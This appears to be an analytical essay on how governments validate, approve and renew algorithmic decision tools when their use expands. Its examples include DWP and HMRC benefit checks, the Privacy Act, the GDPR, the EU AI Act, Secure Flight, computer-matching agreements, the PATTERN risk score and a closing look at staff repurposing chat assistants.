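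Currie and Spring found that DWP had written a separate data protection assessment for each of the four models but released them only after a requester complained to the information regulator. DWP told someone else who asked for the models' assessments in December 2023 that the work had not begun.

In October 2025 the advances model was still the only one in use. The auditors listed four others in development or testing: the models for partners, self-employment and financial assets, and one to help staff find and correct errors in existing claims. They no longer listed the housing model. A year later, DWP told Parliament that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, which would still allow a model that sends requests to a caseworker. In November 2026 it was testing a model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select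 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### A pilot that tested a different process

A tested check can quickly become an untested one, as happened at HMRC, the UK tax authority, which pays Child Benefit. In 2021 HMRC realised it could use the Home Office's airline records to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments.

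When HMRC began the first full rollout in August 2025, it dropped an early check of payroll records, which can show that someone is still working in the UK. By October it had suspended 23,794 child benefit claims. It later confirmed that about 14,000 of them (59%) were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the airline records showed only that they had left.

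The pilot tested a process that included the payroll check, but HMRC then ran the program without that check. Its internal auditors found that no single person was responsible for the program and that it was unclear who had to approve major changes, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. Nobody had formally assessed the risks of the decisions.

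HMRC restored the payroll check that autumn. Since March 2026, it has given people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payment. The first rollout still saved £60 million, so the airline records were worth using.

Together, the British cases suggest what an agency should be able to show before it describes an extension as tested:

- **The tested version is the one that will run.** Removing a single check can be enough to make a pilot's results irrelevant.
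- **A new outcome has its own model and its own test.** DWP's work on undeclared partners and self-employment meets the first half of this condition, but it has not published test results.
- **Random cases stay in the mix after launch.** Staff can then keep measuring how much better the flags are than chance.
- **A flag costs people little until someone has checked it.** A day's delay is easier to put right than a suspended payment.
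- **A named person must approve each change and is free to refuse.** HMRC had nobody in this role. DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the advances model's owner, but that unit also develops the department's fraud checks, so its head has reasons to say yes.

DWP's newest trial will be harder to justify than the advances model. People whose claims go to Targeted Case Review have two weeks to send evidence, compared with the 30 days Texas gave voters flagged by SAVE, and DWP can suspend their Universal Credit if they miss the deadline. The one-day delay DWP measured for advances therefore doesn't show how much a wrong flag would harm them.

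## Rules that apply when a system is put to a new use

Nobody had to approve HMRC's decision to drop its payroll check. Several governments have rules meant to prevent this by making an agency justify a new use before it begins. Some rules cover personal data, whatever tool processes it, and others cover the software itself.

A hypothetical case shows how these rules differ. Suppose a child-protection team has reports about 1,000 families and can visit 200 of them this month. Its manager learns that the housing office has a score for overpayments. She reasons that parents who get their benefits wrong may also be struggling at home, so she asks for the scores and sends social workers to the highest-scoring families first. The software and the records it draws on are the same as before, but the score is now used for a different decision, about different people, to predict a different outcome,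 with different consequences.

Nobody knows whether the score is useful for this. If 50 of the 1,000 families have a child in serious danger and the score is unrelated to danger, the team will reach about 10 of them, the same as if it chose families at random. Experienced staff who read the reports might have reached 25. The model would still predict overpayments as well as it did when it passed its tests.

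### The US Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after proposals for a central federal data center caused a public outcry. The act covers records about people that federal agencies can look up by name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record, even to another agency, without the person's written consent unless an exception applies.

New uses often depend on the exception for "routine use", which means a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In the SAVE case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that the purposes must be compatible and that the agency must have listed the use in a public notice. The agency must announce a new use in the Federal Register at least 30 days beforehand and invite written comments. It must also inform Congress.

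The agency is the first to judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, and the outcome depends heavily on the test it applies. Guidance that OMB, the White House budget office, issued in 1987 lets an agency count as compatible any use it considers "necessary and proper". Judges have applied a stricter test, looking for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes. Judge Sooknanan used the stricter test and saw no connection between assessing people for Social Security and checking voter rolls.

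An agency that skips these steps faces no automatic penalty. People can sue under the Privacy Act over some violations, but the Act does not authorize courts to halt an unannounced use. The League of Women Voters therefore relied on a more general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. The new SAVE had been running for 13 months by the time the League won.

The Act would apply to the child-protection scheme if a federal agency held the scores and sent them to a county. Recovering overpaid benefits and protecting children have little in common, so the agency would struggle to justify the disclosure as a routine use. Another exception allows disclosure in compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety. That exception could cover a warning about one child, but it is a poor fit for a ranked list of 1,000 families.

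However, the Act's limits on disclosure bind only federal agencies, while American child-protection teams mostly work for states and counties, as do many benefits offices. The Act would therefore not cover the most likely version of the scheme. Even within a federal agency, staff who need a record for their duties can see it without any compatibility test.

The Act also requires agencies to keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people they make decisions about. Judge Sooknanan wrote in a footnote that the agencies behind SAVE had evidently violated the accuracy rules, although she based her ruling on other grounds. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring validation, but it covers only the accuracy of the records. The housing office's earnings data could be accurate and still be useless for judging whether a child is safe.

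### Purpose limits in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers local offices as well as national ones. An agency must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) sets out a test for agencies that want to use data for something else and have neither the person's consent nor a suitable law to rely on. They must consider at least five things, and the housing office would do badly on most of them:

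- **The link between the purposes.** Paying rent support correctly has little to do with protecting children.
- **The context in which the agency collected the data.** Claimants handed over their records because they needed help with rent and could not realistically refuse.
- **The nature of the data.** Records about children and family circumstances are sensitive, and health or criminal records would count even more heavily.
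- **The consequences for people.** A high score could bring an investigation of someone's fitness as a parent.
- **The safeguards.** Replacing names with codes is a common one, but social workers need to know which door to knock on.

The agency carries out this test itself. It normally has to tell people about a new purpose before it starts, and if the use is likely to pose a high risk, it must assess the impact first. A regulator can order the agency to stop. Each country decides whether its public bodies can also be fined. The Dutch fine over FSV was partly for failing to specify the register's purpose in advance.

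The GDPR would therefore probably cover a quiet arrangement between two managers. But legislators can avoid the compatibility test by authorizing the new use, as long as the law is necessary and proportionate to an important aim. They would readily pass such a law to protect children.

A regulator could still object that a score cannot be necessary for protecting children if it fails to find those in danger. This is a good argument, and it makes accuracy relevant to a legal test that does not mention it. But the regulator would need evidence of the score's accuracy, and the GDPR does not clearly require the agency to produce any. The GDPR's accuracy principle covers personal data, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to predictions.

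### The German ruling on police data analysis

Police work falls under separate EU rules, and in Germany the constitution adds further limits. On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across data they had stored for different purposes. Police in Hesse were already doing this thousands of times a year on a platform built with Palantir's software.

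The judges held that analyzing data intrudes on people's rights in its own way and needs its own justification, even when police already lawfully hold the data. Software that links many records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. The wider the range of data and methods, the stronger the justification must be. If a law sets few limits on either, police may run the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as someone's life, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger.

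Neither law met this standard. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, restricting its use in the meantime. Under this approach, legislators must set the limits, and the police cannot decide for themselves that a new analysis resembles an old one.

The ruling would affect the child-protection team only by analogy. If a German state authorized the scheme by law, parents could argue that ranking them creates new knowledge about each family and needs its own threshold. A child's life is certainly important enough to meet such a threshold, but a high overpayment score does not point to a specific danger. This objection is better than those most of the data rules offer, but it concerns how far the state may intrude, so it would apply even to a perfectly accurate score.

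### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Much of the EU's AI Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Some purposes make a system high-risk, and its provider must then manage its risks, check its data, design it for human oversight, and show that it is accurate enough for that purpose.

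Vendors cannot easily avoid a high-risk classification by being vague about a system's purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, and excluding them in one line of the terms of service is not enough.

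An agency that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in 2026, this happens in three situations:

- The agency puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

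A benefits office that set up a general chatbot to judge claims would be in the third situation. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor could therefore leave the agency with all of the responsibility but without the information it needs.

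A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same agency keeps using the system. For benefits systems, providers do this assessment themselves. National authorities can check their work, and each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

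### Where the child-protection scheme fits in the AI Act

The housing office's score is clearly high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, which counts as high-risk even when a caseworker makes the decision.

The new use is harder to classify because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not mention child-protection visits. Two entries come close. One covers eligibility for essential public services, but parents do not apply for a visit from a social worker who suspects neglect. The other covers a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which fits child abuse well, but it applies only to law enforcement and bodies acting for it. AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, studied a tool for detecting child neglect in hospitals and concluded that the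 tool did not directly affect people in the listed areas.

The result could depend on how the two offices organize the work. If the housing office runs one system for both purposes, the change is a substantial modification of a high-risk system and requires a new assessment. But the Commission advises in its draft that when a credit score has several purposes, the assessment should cover only the high-risk one. If the same applies to benefits scores, the provider could reassess the fraud check and not the visits.

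Alternatively, the child-protection team could take its own copy of the software and use it only to rank visits. That copy might not be high-risk, and Article 25 has no provision for a system that leaves the high-risk category. If so, the office would have fewer duties when investigating parents than when checking their rent. A stricter reading is possible, and the Commission has not settled the question.

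The European Commission can add uses to the list if they fall within one of the list's eight areas and pose a comparable risk. The Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that many governments saw no need for changes yet, largely because the high-risk rules had not started to apply.

The Act's ban on social scoring might apply to the scheme instead. AEQUITAS explains that the ban covers scores based on people's behavior or personal characteristics over time, if they lead to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated social context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The project cleared the hospital tool partly because the data and the consequences both stayed within the hospital. The housing office could not make that argument, because its rent records would lead to a social worker visiting someone's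 home. A court would still have to decide whether a visit is unfavorable treatment and whether an overpayment score measures the right kind of behavior or characteristics.

That ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to delay them. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the rules for the listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027. The delay covers Article 25. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act, but a conformity assessment has little to check until the high-risk requirements apply.

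Older systems have more time to comply, because the Act covers them only after "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Reusing a score doesn't change its design, so the housing office could argue that it has until 2030. Officials also lack guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still writing that guidance in June 2026.

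### Canada's directive

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, addresses changes to a system more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use and to update it when the system's functionality or scope changes. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people affected, and it places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must publish the results.

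Higher levels bring more duties. At the top two, a person must make the final decision, and systems at the highest level need approval from the Treasury Board. Departments also have to test for bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterward. The directive covers software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning, so a department could not avoid it by using a simple formula.

A federal department that wanted to rank families for visits would have to describe a different decision with consequences much harder to reverse, and the impact level would probably rise. But provinces and territories run most child protection in Canada, and the directive does not bind them. The directive also depends on someone noticing that the scope has changed. A housing manager who emails a spreadsheet of scores may not think she has changed a system. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury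 Board can impose administrative consequences, but the system does not automatically stop.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

The American equivalent is a memorandum to federal agencies known as M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on things like rights, safety or access to government services. Before an agency puts such a use into operation, it must:

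- test the AI in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world;
- write an impact assessment;
- have someone in the agency who did not work on the AI review that assessment;
- get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.

If a use falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must stop it.

OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A significant change of context, scope or intended purpose counts as one. This is a good definition because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds. Each impact assessment must explain how the agency will reassess the AI after such a change, but the agency writes that procedure itself.

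OMB also tells agencies to reuse models, code and existing assessments of performance, and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This saves work when the uses are alike, but it also gives officials who are short of time a reason to describe a new use as closely related to an old one.

An agency can avoid the requirements in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact.

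Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them about their progress, though some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security, whose high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, had not posted an updated inventory, and neither had the Justice Department or Health and Human Services.

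Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Department of Energy had one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. More often, agencies relabeled tools as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But relabeling removes every requirement at once, so outsiders should examine it at least as closely as waivers.

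The memorandum would apply to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency that provides child-protection services in some tribal communities, but not to a county's child-protection team. The bureau would probably have to test the score against harm to children, unless it decided that the score only sets the order of visits and is not a principal basis for any decision. Families could not sue to enforce the memorandum, which creates no rights for the public. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would leave out an overpayment check built from fixed rules and income averaging of the kind used in Robodebt.

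### Legal permission and evidence

The rules differ most in whether anyone has to find out if the score works for its new purpose.

| Rule | Would it stop or delay the scheme? | Must anyone test the score against harm to children? |
|---|---|---|
| US Privacy Act | Yes, if a federal agency sends out the scores; no, for local offices | No |
| GDPR | Probably, unless a law authorizes the scheme | Not directly, though a regulator could ask |
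| German ruling | Only by analogy | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Perhaps, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, if the new use counts as high-risk |
| AI Act, social-scoring ban | Perhaps, already | No |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for a federal department; no, for a province | Partly, through bias tests and monitoring |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for a federal agency that treats the use as high-impact | Yes |

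The data rules require officials to show that a use is lawful and compatible with the original purpose, which they can often do without any evidence about accuracy. The Privacy Act lists nine items for a public notice, including the categories of people, the uses and the responsible official, but not an error rate. Laws on computer matching between agencies also require written agreements that expire, but those too begin with authority to share the data.

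The rules that require testing cover fewer cases. None of the American rules in the table would normally require a city housing office or a county child-protection team to test the score, although state law might. In Europe, the GDPR would apply immediately, but a duty to test the score might come years later or never.

Data regulators can fairly reply that validation is not their job. They protect people from officials who know too much or use what they know unfairly, and that protection matters even more when a tool works well. Agencies should also settle the legal question first, so that they don't spend months validating a use the law may forbid. But if an agency seeks only legal approval, the tool may still fail at its new task. The housing office could obtain a new law, publish a notice and answer every comment, and still send social workers to the wrong families.

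## Approvals that expire or must be renewed

Legal permission to use a tool usually lasts until somebody challenges it, so a tool that fails at its task can run lawfully for years. Some governments have tried to prevent this by keeping a system off until it passes a review, or by setting an end date for its approval so that officials must justify it again. Three American programs and one French program show how well these methods work.

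### An airline screening system that had to wait

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began building CAPPS II to replace the passenger screening that airlines ran in their own reservation systems. Each passenger would give a name, address, phone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would score how likely the identity was to be genuine, and TSA's software would then search government databases and rate the passenger as an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers rated "unknown" would get extra screening, and those rated "unacceptable" would be denied a boarding pass and referred to the police. TSA expected to single out 1% to 3% of passengers, compared with about 15% under the old system.

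CAPPS II, TSA's passenger screening system, was originally meant to catch foreign terrorists. In August 2003, before it had screened anyone, TSA announced that the system would also look for domestic terrorists. The agency said it might later use CAPPS II to identify people wanted for violent crimes and people who were in the country illegally or had overstayed a visa. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) warned that these additions could distract TSA from threats to aircraft, increase the number of passengers it wrongly flagged and erode public trust.

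Officials at DHS, TSA's parent department, denied that this was an expansion, arguing that catching violent fugitives makes flying safer and that controlling immigration is part of the department's mission. A purpose that broad, like "to support program integrity", sets almost no limit on how a tool can be used.

Congress had barred TSA from deploying CAPPS II until it dealt with eight issues, such as the accuracy of the databases and a way for passengers to correct errors. By January 2004 TSA had fully dealt with one, the creation of an internal oversight board. It needed about 1.5 million passenger records for testing, but airlines would not hand them over because of privacy concerns, so TSA had tested its search tools on 32 simulated records based on the travel plans of staff and contractors who volunteered. DHS canceled CAPPS II that August.

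Its successor, Secure Flight, had the narrower task of comparing passengers with terrorist watch lists, a job it was to take over from the airlines. In October 2004 Congress set ten conditions for it. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify that the program met all ten before using it for anything but tests, and GAO had to check.

| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | GAO: 1 condition addressed, 9 under way |
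| September 2008 | DHS certifies that it has met all 10 |
| Early January 2009 | GAO: 5 generally not achieved |
| Late January 2009 | GAO: 6 achieved, 3 conditionally achieved, 1 not achieved |
| April 2009 | GAO: 9 achieved, 1 conditionally achieved |
| April 2010 | GAO: all 10 achieved |

The first of these reviews is GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005). In June 2006, Nextgov (2006) reported that TSA had carried out none of the improvements GAO had recommended the year before.

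The rows for September 2008 and early January 2009 are the most telling. In September, DHS concluded that it had met every condition, but a few months later GAO disagreed about half of them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), TSA had not shown that the system was ready to operate. TSA then took further steps and supplied more documents, and within weeks GAO judged that the system could begin operating. The quick reversal suggests that part of the problem was missing evidence, not faulty software. The last condition, on cost and schedule estimates, was not met until 2010 (GAO, 2010). Secure Flight therefore took more than four years to start operating and five and a half years to meet every condition.

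The wait left a security gap for four years. Airlines were still doing the matching, and their lists omitted some known or suspected terrorists because the government was reluctant to share intelligence with private companies and foreign countries.

*GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, published by the right-to-travel campaign Papers, Please!, argued that GAO had redefined the conditions in order to approve the program. The criticism had some basis, because GAO counted a condition as "generally achieved" when TSA had completed the key activities related to it, which is easier to show than a particular level of accuracy.

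### What happened to Secure Flight after approval

Nobody had to repeat the review when the program changed. In 2009 GAO noted that TSA had no plan to periodically test how well the system matched names, and recommended making one. GAO's own duty to review the program lasted only until TSA had met all ten conditions.

After an attempted attack on a US-bound flight in December 2009, TSA began using additional criteria to pick out high-risk passengers who might not be on any watch list. By 2014, Secure Flight was classifying passengers as high, low or unknown risk, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014). CAPPS II was also meant to sort passengers into three categories.

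The program has since expanded to immigration enforcement, one of the uses that helped make CAPPS II controversial. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites an April 2026 Reuters report that TSA had given ICE records on more than 31,000 travelers, leading to more than 800 arrests. In one case, ICE officers found a mother and daughter with a removal order at San Francisco's airport, then detained and deported them. That is about one arrest for every 39 records overall, but this ratio is not an error rate, since ICE may have had many reasons not to arrest someone.

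Ha Nguyen McNeill of TSA disputed the description when a member of Congress asked her about it. "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information," she said. But TSA documents released in 2026 cite its 2008 Secure Flight rule as the agency's authority to share data with ICE (Government Executive, 2026). TSA is therefore using a rule from the program's launch to justify a use that began long after the reviews ended.

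### Data-matching agreements that last 18 months

Congress included a recurring check in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Lawmakers worried that federal agencies would go on "fishing expeditions" through each other's records and cut people's benefits without checking the results. The act covers computerized comparisons of records when agencies use them to decide who is eligible for a federal benefit, recover payments or manage federal staff.

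Before such a match begins, the two agencies must sign an agreement that sets out its purpose, legal authority, expected savings and the accuracy of the records. Each agency's data integrity board, made up of senior officials and the inspector general, must approve the agreement. Congress and the public then get notice. An agreement lasts 18 months, and the boards can extend it for another 12, after which the agencies need a new one.

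The act also requires agencies to verify a match and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting a benefit. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) gives an example from Alabama, which began checking the citizenship of children who applied for public health insurance against Social Security records. In the first year, according to a policy analyst, the match wrongly identified more than 1,000 children, who would have been denied coverage if nobody had verified the results.

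The boards have a much weaker record. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programs at 14 agencies and examined 277 agreements in depth. The new process had not led the boards to cancel or refuse any match, and the auditors found no evidence that the boards used the privacy requirements to decide whether to approve one.

Twenty years later, GAO looked at seven agencies with 82 agreements in force, all approved by the agencies' boards. The law forbids approval without an analysis showing that a match is likely to be cost-effective, unless a law already requires the match. Only two of the agencies' 68 analyses covered all four basic costs and benefits that GAO looked for. The Department of Agriculture's board approved an analysis that contained no estimates. Only the Department of Veterans Affairs could show that its board had carried out the required annual review. Department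 of Labor officials said they did not know where at OMB to send their reports.

In 2025 the Treasury's board approved 2 new agreements, renewed 56 and re-established 4. It terminated one, rejected none and granted every extension requested, according to the Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025*.

A board that never refuses anything may still be useful if officials drop weak proposals before submitting them. There is some evidence of this. DHS officials told GAO that they avoided matching agreements because the reviews took so much work, and investigators at several agencies were reluctant to start one. But paperwork deters good projects as well as bad ones. And a board that approves an analysis with no figures is not checking whether a match is worth the money, however carefully officials choose what to submit.

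The short life of the agreements may make the reviews worse. Social Security officials said that an agreement takes about a year on average to process or renew. If it lasts 18 months, staff must start the renewal about six months after the match begins, when there are few results to examine. The SSA Office of the Inspector General recommended longer agreements. Because the act exempts matches for statistical purposes, investigators at Veterans Affairs first ran a pilot on a small part of the data without an agreement. They sought one for the full match only after the pilot had shown that the match was worthwhile.

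### Exemptions from the matching rules

Some uses never reach a board. In 2013 DHS considered SAVE outside the act because it did not compare two complete sets of records. Other agencies thought the act did cover searches for one person at a time, and OMB had not settled the question. Voting is not a federal benefit, so checks on whole voter rolls also seem to fall outside the act's definition.

Congress has loosened the requirement several times. It exempted certain matches of prisoner data in 1999 and the health department's matches to find fraud in 2010. In 2013 it allowed agreements aimed at improper payments to last up to three years, and in 2016 it exempted inspectors general altogether.

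The latest change affects Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that lets agencies check people against several databases, such as a list of deaths, before paying them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to reduce barriers to using data against fraud, including by waiving the matching-agreement requirement where the law allows. OMB's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) gives instructions for a four-year waiver, and the Treasury followed with a Federal Register notice (2025) that September.

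A waiver makes sense for a simple check that agencies run constantly, and OMB set criteria for which matching programs qualify. But the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* notes that a match in Do Not Pay does not necessarily mean that a person is ineligible. Agencies still need to confirm each match, and the expiring agreements were one place where they had to write down how they would do so.

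### The yearly review of PATTERN

The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to review and validate PATTERN, the federal prison system's risk score, every year and to publish the results. The review must also look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups. Unlike a matching agreement, PATTERN's approval does not expire if the review is late or finds problems.

The first review found serious mistakes. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the work of two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, whom the Justice Department hired in August 2020, after prisons had been using the score for seven months. Some of the mistakes were in the published scoring rules. For example, on the scale for violent reoffending by women, the points for criminal history ran from 0 to 20 instead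 of 0 to 10.

Other errors were in the data that the developers had used to build the model:

- They counted people who had taken part in a program as having completed it.
- They counted each day in a prison factory job as a separate work program.
- They used prisoners' ages at release, while prison staff used their ages on the day of the assessment.

The developers had a tight deadline, and a government shutdown left them even less time. Their tests produced AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, which were good but did not reveal these problems.

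The consultants corrected the data, recalculated the weights and compared the two versions on 130,669 people then in prison. The corrected version put 14,170 of them, or 10.8%, in a different risk category. The line between low and medium risk matters most, because people rated medium or higher cannot use the credits they earn to leave early.

| Change after correction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
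| From medium risk to low | 2,793 | 100 |
| From low risk to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |

The errors therefore wrongly kept about 2,900 people above the line and put about 2,600 below it. The institute concluded that the errors had not yet affected anyone's credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programs. But the Bureau of Prisons had also been using the scores to help choose people for home confinement, and the institute did not estimate how the errors had affected those choices.

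The response was slow. The institute first announced that the bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. It then revised its report to reduce that number to the 1,745 people affected by errors in the scoring rules, because the Attorney General had not approved the corrected model. It also postponed the first annual validation until the tool had been fixed. A year later, in January 2022, NPR's Carrie Johnson reported that about 14,000 people were still waiting for the department to re-evaluate them.

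By then a second review had found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some prisoners of color. It rated 7% of Black people in the sample as minimum risk, compared with 21% of white people. This difference does not by itself prove bias, because the groups may differ in their actual rates of re-arrest. The prediction errors are stronger evidence, because they are measured against what happened.

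Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the department to suspend PATTERN until it had dealt with these problems. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies such tools, thought the tool might be worth saving because the alternative is the judgment of people who have their own biases. The department kept using PATTERN and considered moving the cutoffs between categories. In 2022 it adopted a corrected version with new cutoffs.

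Much of the review's effect came from its publication, which let defense lawyers and civil rights groups quote the department's own figures to Congress and journalists. But the tool stayed in use throughout, and the delay harmed prisoners.

### France's camera experiment

A 2023 French law, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators run algorithmic video surveillance on camera footage at large public events, but only until March 31, 2025. The software looked for events such as abandoned bags, dense crowds and people entering closed areas. The law did not allow facial recognition, and it required an independent evaluation.

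The evaluation committee, chaired by the senior administrative judge Christian Vigouroux, found that performance varied widely by task and location. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but unreliable at spotting abandoned objects. Findings like these would justify continuing some uses and dropping others.

Parliament instead voted to extend the whole experiment until March 2027, in an addition to a transport security law. On April 24, 2025, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The judges did not rule on whether the software worked. The experiment had already passed its end date, so it no longer had a legal basis. The government then proposed a new extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

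### Whether renewal becomes routine

A common objection to expiry dates is that officials soon treat renewal as a formality. Renewal still takes staff time, and it may give a tool more legitimacy than it deserves, since an agency can point to a string of approvals. The matching agreements support this objection, but the four checks differ in ways that help explain why some had more effect than others.

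| Check | Who reviews | If nobody approves | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Flight's ten conditions | GAO, which works for Congress | The system stays off | Detailed, after each review |
| Matching agreements | Each agency's own officials | The match must stop | Little |
| PATTERN's annual review | Consultants hired by the Justice Department | The tool keeps running | Detailed |
| French camera experiment | An independent committee, then Parliament | The experiment ends | Detailed |

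An expiry date is not enough on its own. Matching agreements expire, but the officials who decide on renewal belong to the agencies that want the match, and outsiders see little of their reasoning. An independent reviewer is not enough either. PATTERN's consultants found errors that its developers had missed, yet thousands of prisoners waited more than a year for a correction because the bureau did not have to act on a bad result.

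Secure Flight had all three features, and it is the only one of the four cases in which a reviewer's finding about readiness clearly held back a launch. In practice, DHS needed GAO's approval and had a strong reason to supply the missing evidence quickly. Four cases are too few to prove that this combination made the difference, and Congress's unusual interest in airline passengers, who include its own members, may also have contributed.

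The French case is harder to classify. The end date forced a public vote, and the committee gave legislators good evidence, but they were free to ignore it. The experiment was interrupted by a procedural mistake that a better-drafted bill would avoid. A rule allowing renewal only for uses that had passed their tests would have given the committee's findings more weight.

A fixed renewal date will miss a change made just after a review, as when TSA added immigration enforcement to Secure Flight, a 2008 program. It will also force staff to repeat reviews of matches that have not changed, as when Social Security officials renewed an unchanged match every 18 months. An agency could give an unchanged match a longer approval and a quick check of its error rates, then use the time saved to fully review a change like TSA's before any names went to ICE.

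## General-purpose models that arrive without a fixed task

An agency can review a change only if somebody notices it. When TSA extended Secure Flight to immigration enforcement, it had to send passenger records to another agency, which left a trail of documents. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produces text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Anyone with access can give it a new task by typing a different prompt, without leaving any trail.

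### How a use changes when the software does not

Suppose the housing office buys a chat assistant to help staff write letters, and its lawyers approve the assistant for that purpose. A caseworker then pastes in a claimant's file and asks whether the claimant seems to be hiding a partner. The answer sounds plausible, so she shares the prompt, and within a month her team uses it to choose whom to interview. The decision, the outcome, the data and the consequence have all changed, although the office has bought nothing new and no engineer has edited the code.

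Engineers had to connect new records when the office changed the data behind its overpayment score, but anyone can paste a file into a chat window without that work.

Scope creep can also happen through agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching a database, filling in a form and sending a message. If an administrator lets the housing office's agent read tax records, the office has a new data-matching tool. If the administrator also lets it edit payment records, the agent can suspend someone's rent support. Each change takes a few minutes and looks to the IT team like a routine access request.

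The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. Agencies often rent models from vendors, which update them and retire old versions, so a prompt tested in spring may run on a different model by autumn. In PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, Kelly Fletcher, the US State Department's chief information officer, said the department used to test a technology carefully and then leave it "etched in stone". It now handles AI differently, which is realistic for tools that change every few months but makes a single test before launch less useful.

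Most official checks begin with a purchase, a software release or an agreement to share data. The EU AI Act and the U.S. memorandum M-25-21 also cover changes of purpose, but someone still has to recognize the change.

### How fast the uses have multiplied

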